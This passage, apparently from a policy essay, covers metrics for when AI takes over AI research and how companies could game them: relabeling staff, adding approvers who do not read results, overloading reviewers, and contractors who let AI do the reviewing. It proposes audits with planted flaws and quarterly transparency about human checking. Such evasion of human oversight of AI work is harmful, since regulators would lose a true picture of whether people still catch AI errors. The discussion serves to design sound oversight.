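A company might want an early date to impress investors or a late one to avoid regulation. The simplest way to manipulate the date is to change job titles. If a company renames its research engineers "reviewers", its count of researchers falls although they do the same work. Moving them to an operations team also lowers the headcount that Chan and colleagues propose, which excludes operational staff. The sample text instead classifies people by what they do, and the code's change history would still show their edits.

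A company that wanted to delay the production date could have an engineer rename a variable in every file, so that a person had worked on every result. The words "in a way that affects the result" exclude this. A nominal director who always accepts the AI's preferred experiment is harder to detect, and auditors would need to question the director as they would in a comprehension audit.

If auditors averaged over people, a company could bring the checking date forward by adding people who approve results without reading them. Suppose 100 careful checkers each have a gap of 30 percentage points between the two rejection rates. Adding 900 such people to approve the same results lowers the average gap to 3 points, although the careful checkers still stop as much bad work as before. Auditors can avoid this problem by counting a result as rejected if anyone rejects it.

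Moving the checking to contractors reduces a company's headcount and payroll without changing how the research gets done. The sample text includes contractors, but auditors would also need access to the contractor's records. A contractor paid per result also has an incentive to let AI do the reviewing, which would give the company a second AI review when it had paid for a human one.

A company can also reach the checking date by giving its reviewers so much work that they stop reading. The date would be accurate, because their checking would no longer change results, but AI might still be making errors that people could catch. Auditors should therefore give the same planted flaws to qualified reviewers who have plenty of time. If the company's own staff catch 2 percent and these reviewers catch 40 percent, human checking has stopped mattering because of the workload, and AI reviewers are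 not yet good enough to replace it.

### Does sharper wording lose sight of the risk?

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 AI researchers, who disagreed about "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from companies or governments. One objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. Another thought any threshold fixed in advance would look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

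The objection applies to the sample text. A laboratory where people help produce 6 percent of the results is hardly safer than one where they help produce 5 percent. Research can also speed up a lot before either date, as it has at Anthropic. And checkers might keep catching planted flaws while understanding less and less of the research.

These are good reasons not to use either date as the trigger for emergency action, but they don't support vaguer wording. A milestone such as "AI does all the research" is no more closely tied to the danger, and it lets whoever interprets it decide whether it has happened. Governments can use other triggers. As illustrations, Fist and colleagues mention thresholds for how fast AI improves and for particular dangers, such as an AI system that develops an efficient attack on a widely used form of encryption. Such triggers would work whether or not checkers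 count as research labor.

Publishing the measurements every quarter would also be more informative than publishing only the dates. If the gap between the two rejection rates fell from 30 points to 18 and then to 9, regulators would have some warning before it dropped below 5. Almost all the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed favored some kind of transparency, and several preferred it to fixed limits. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how often people review or intervene in each type of task, though they would not legally require this. It would also be important to publish the results of comprehension audits, because neither date measures whether people understand what they approve.
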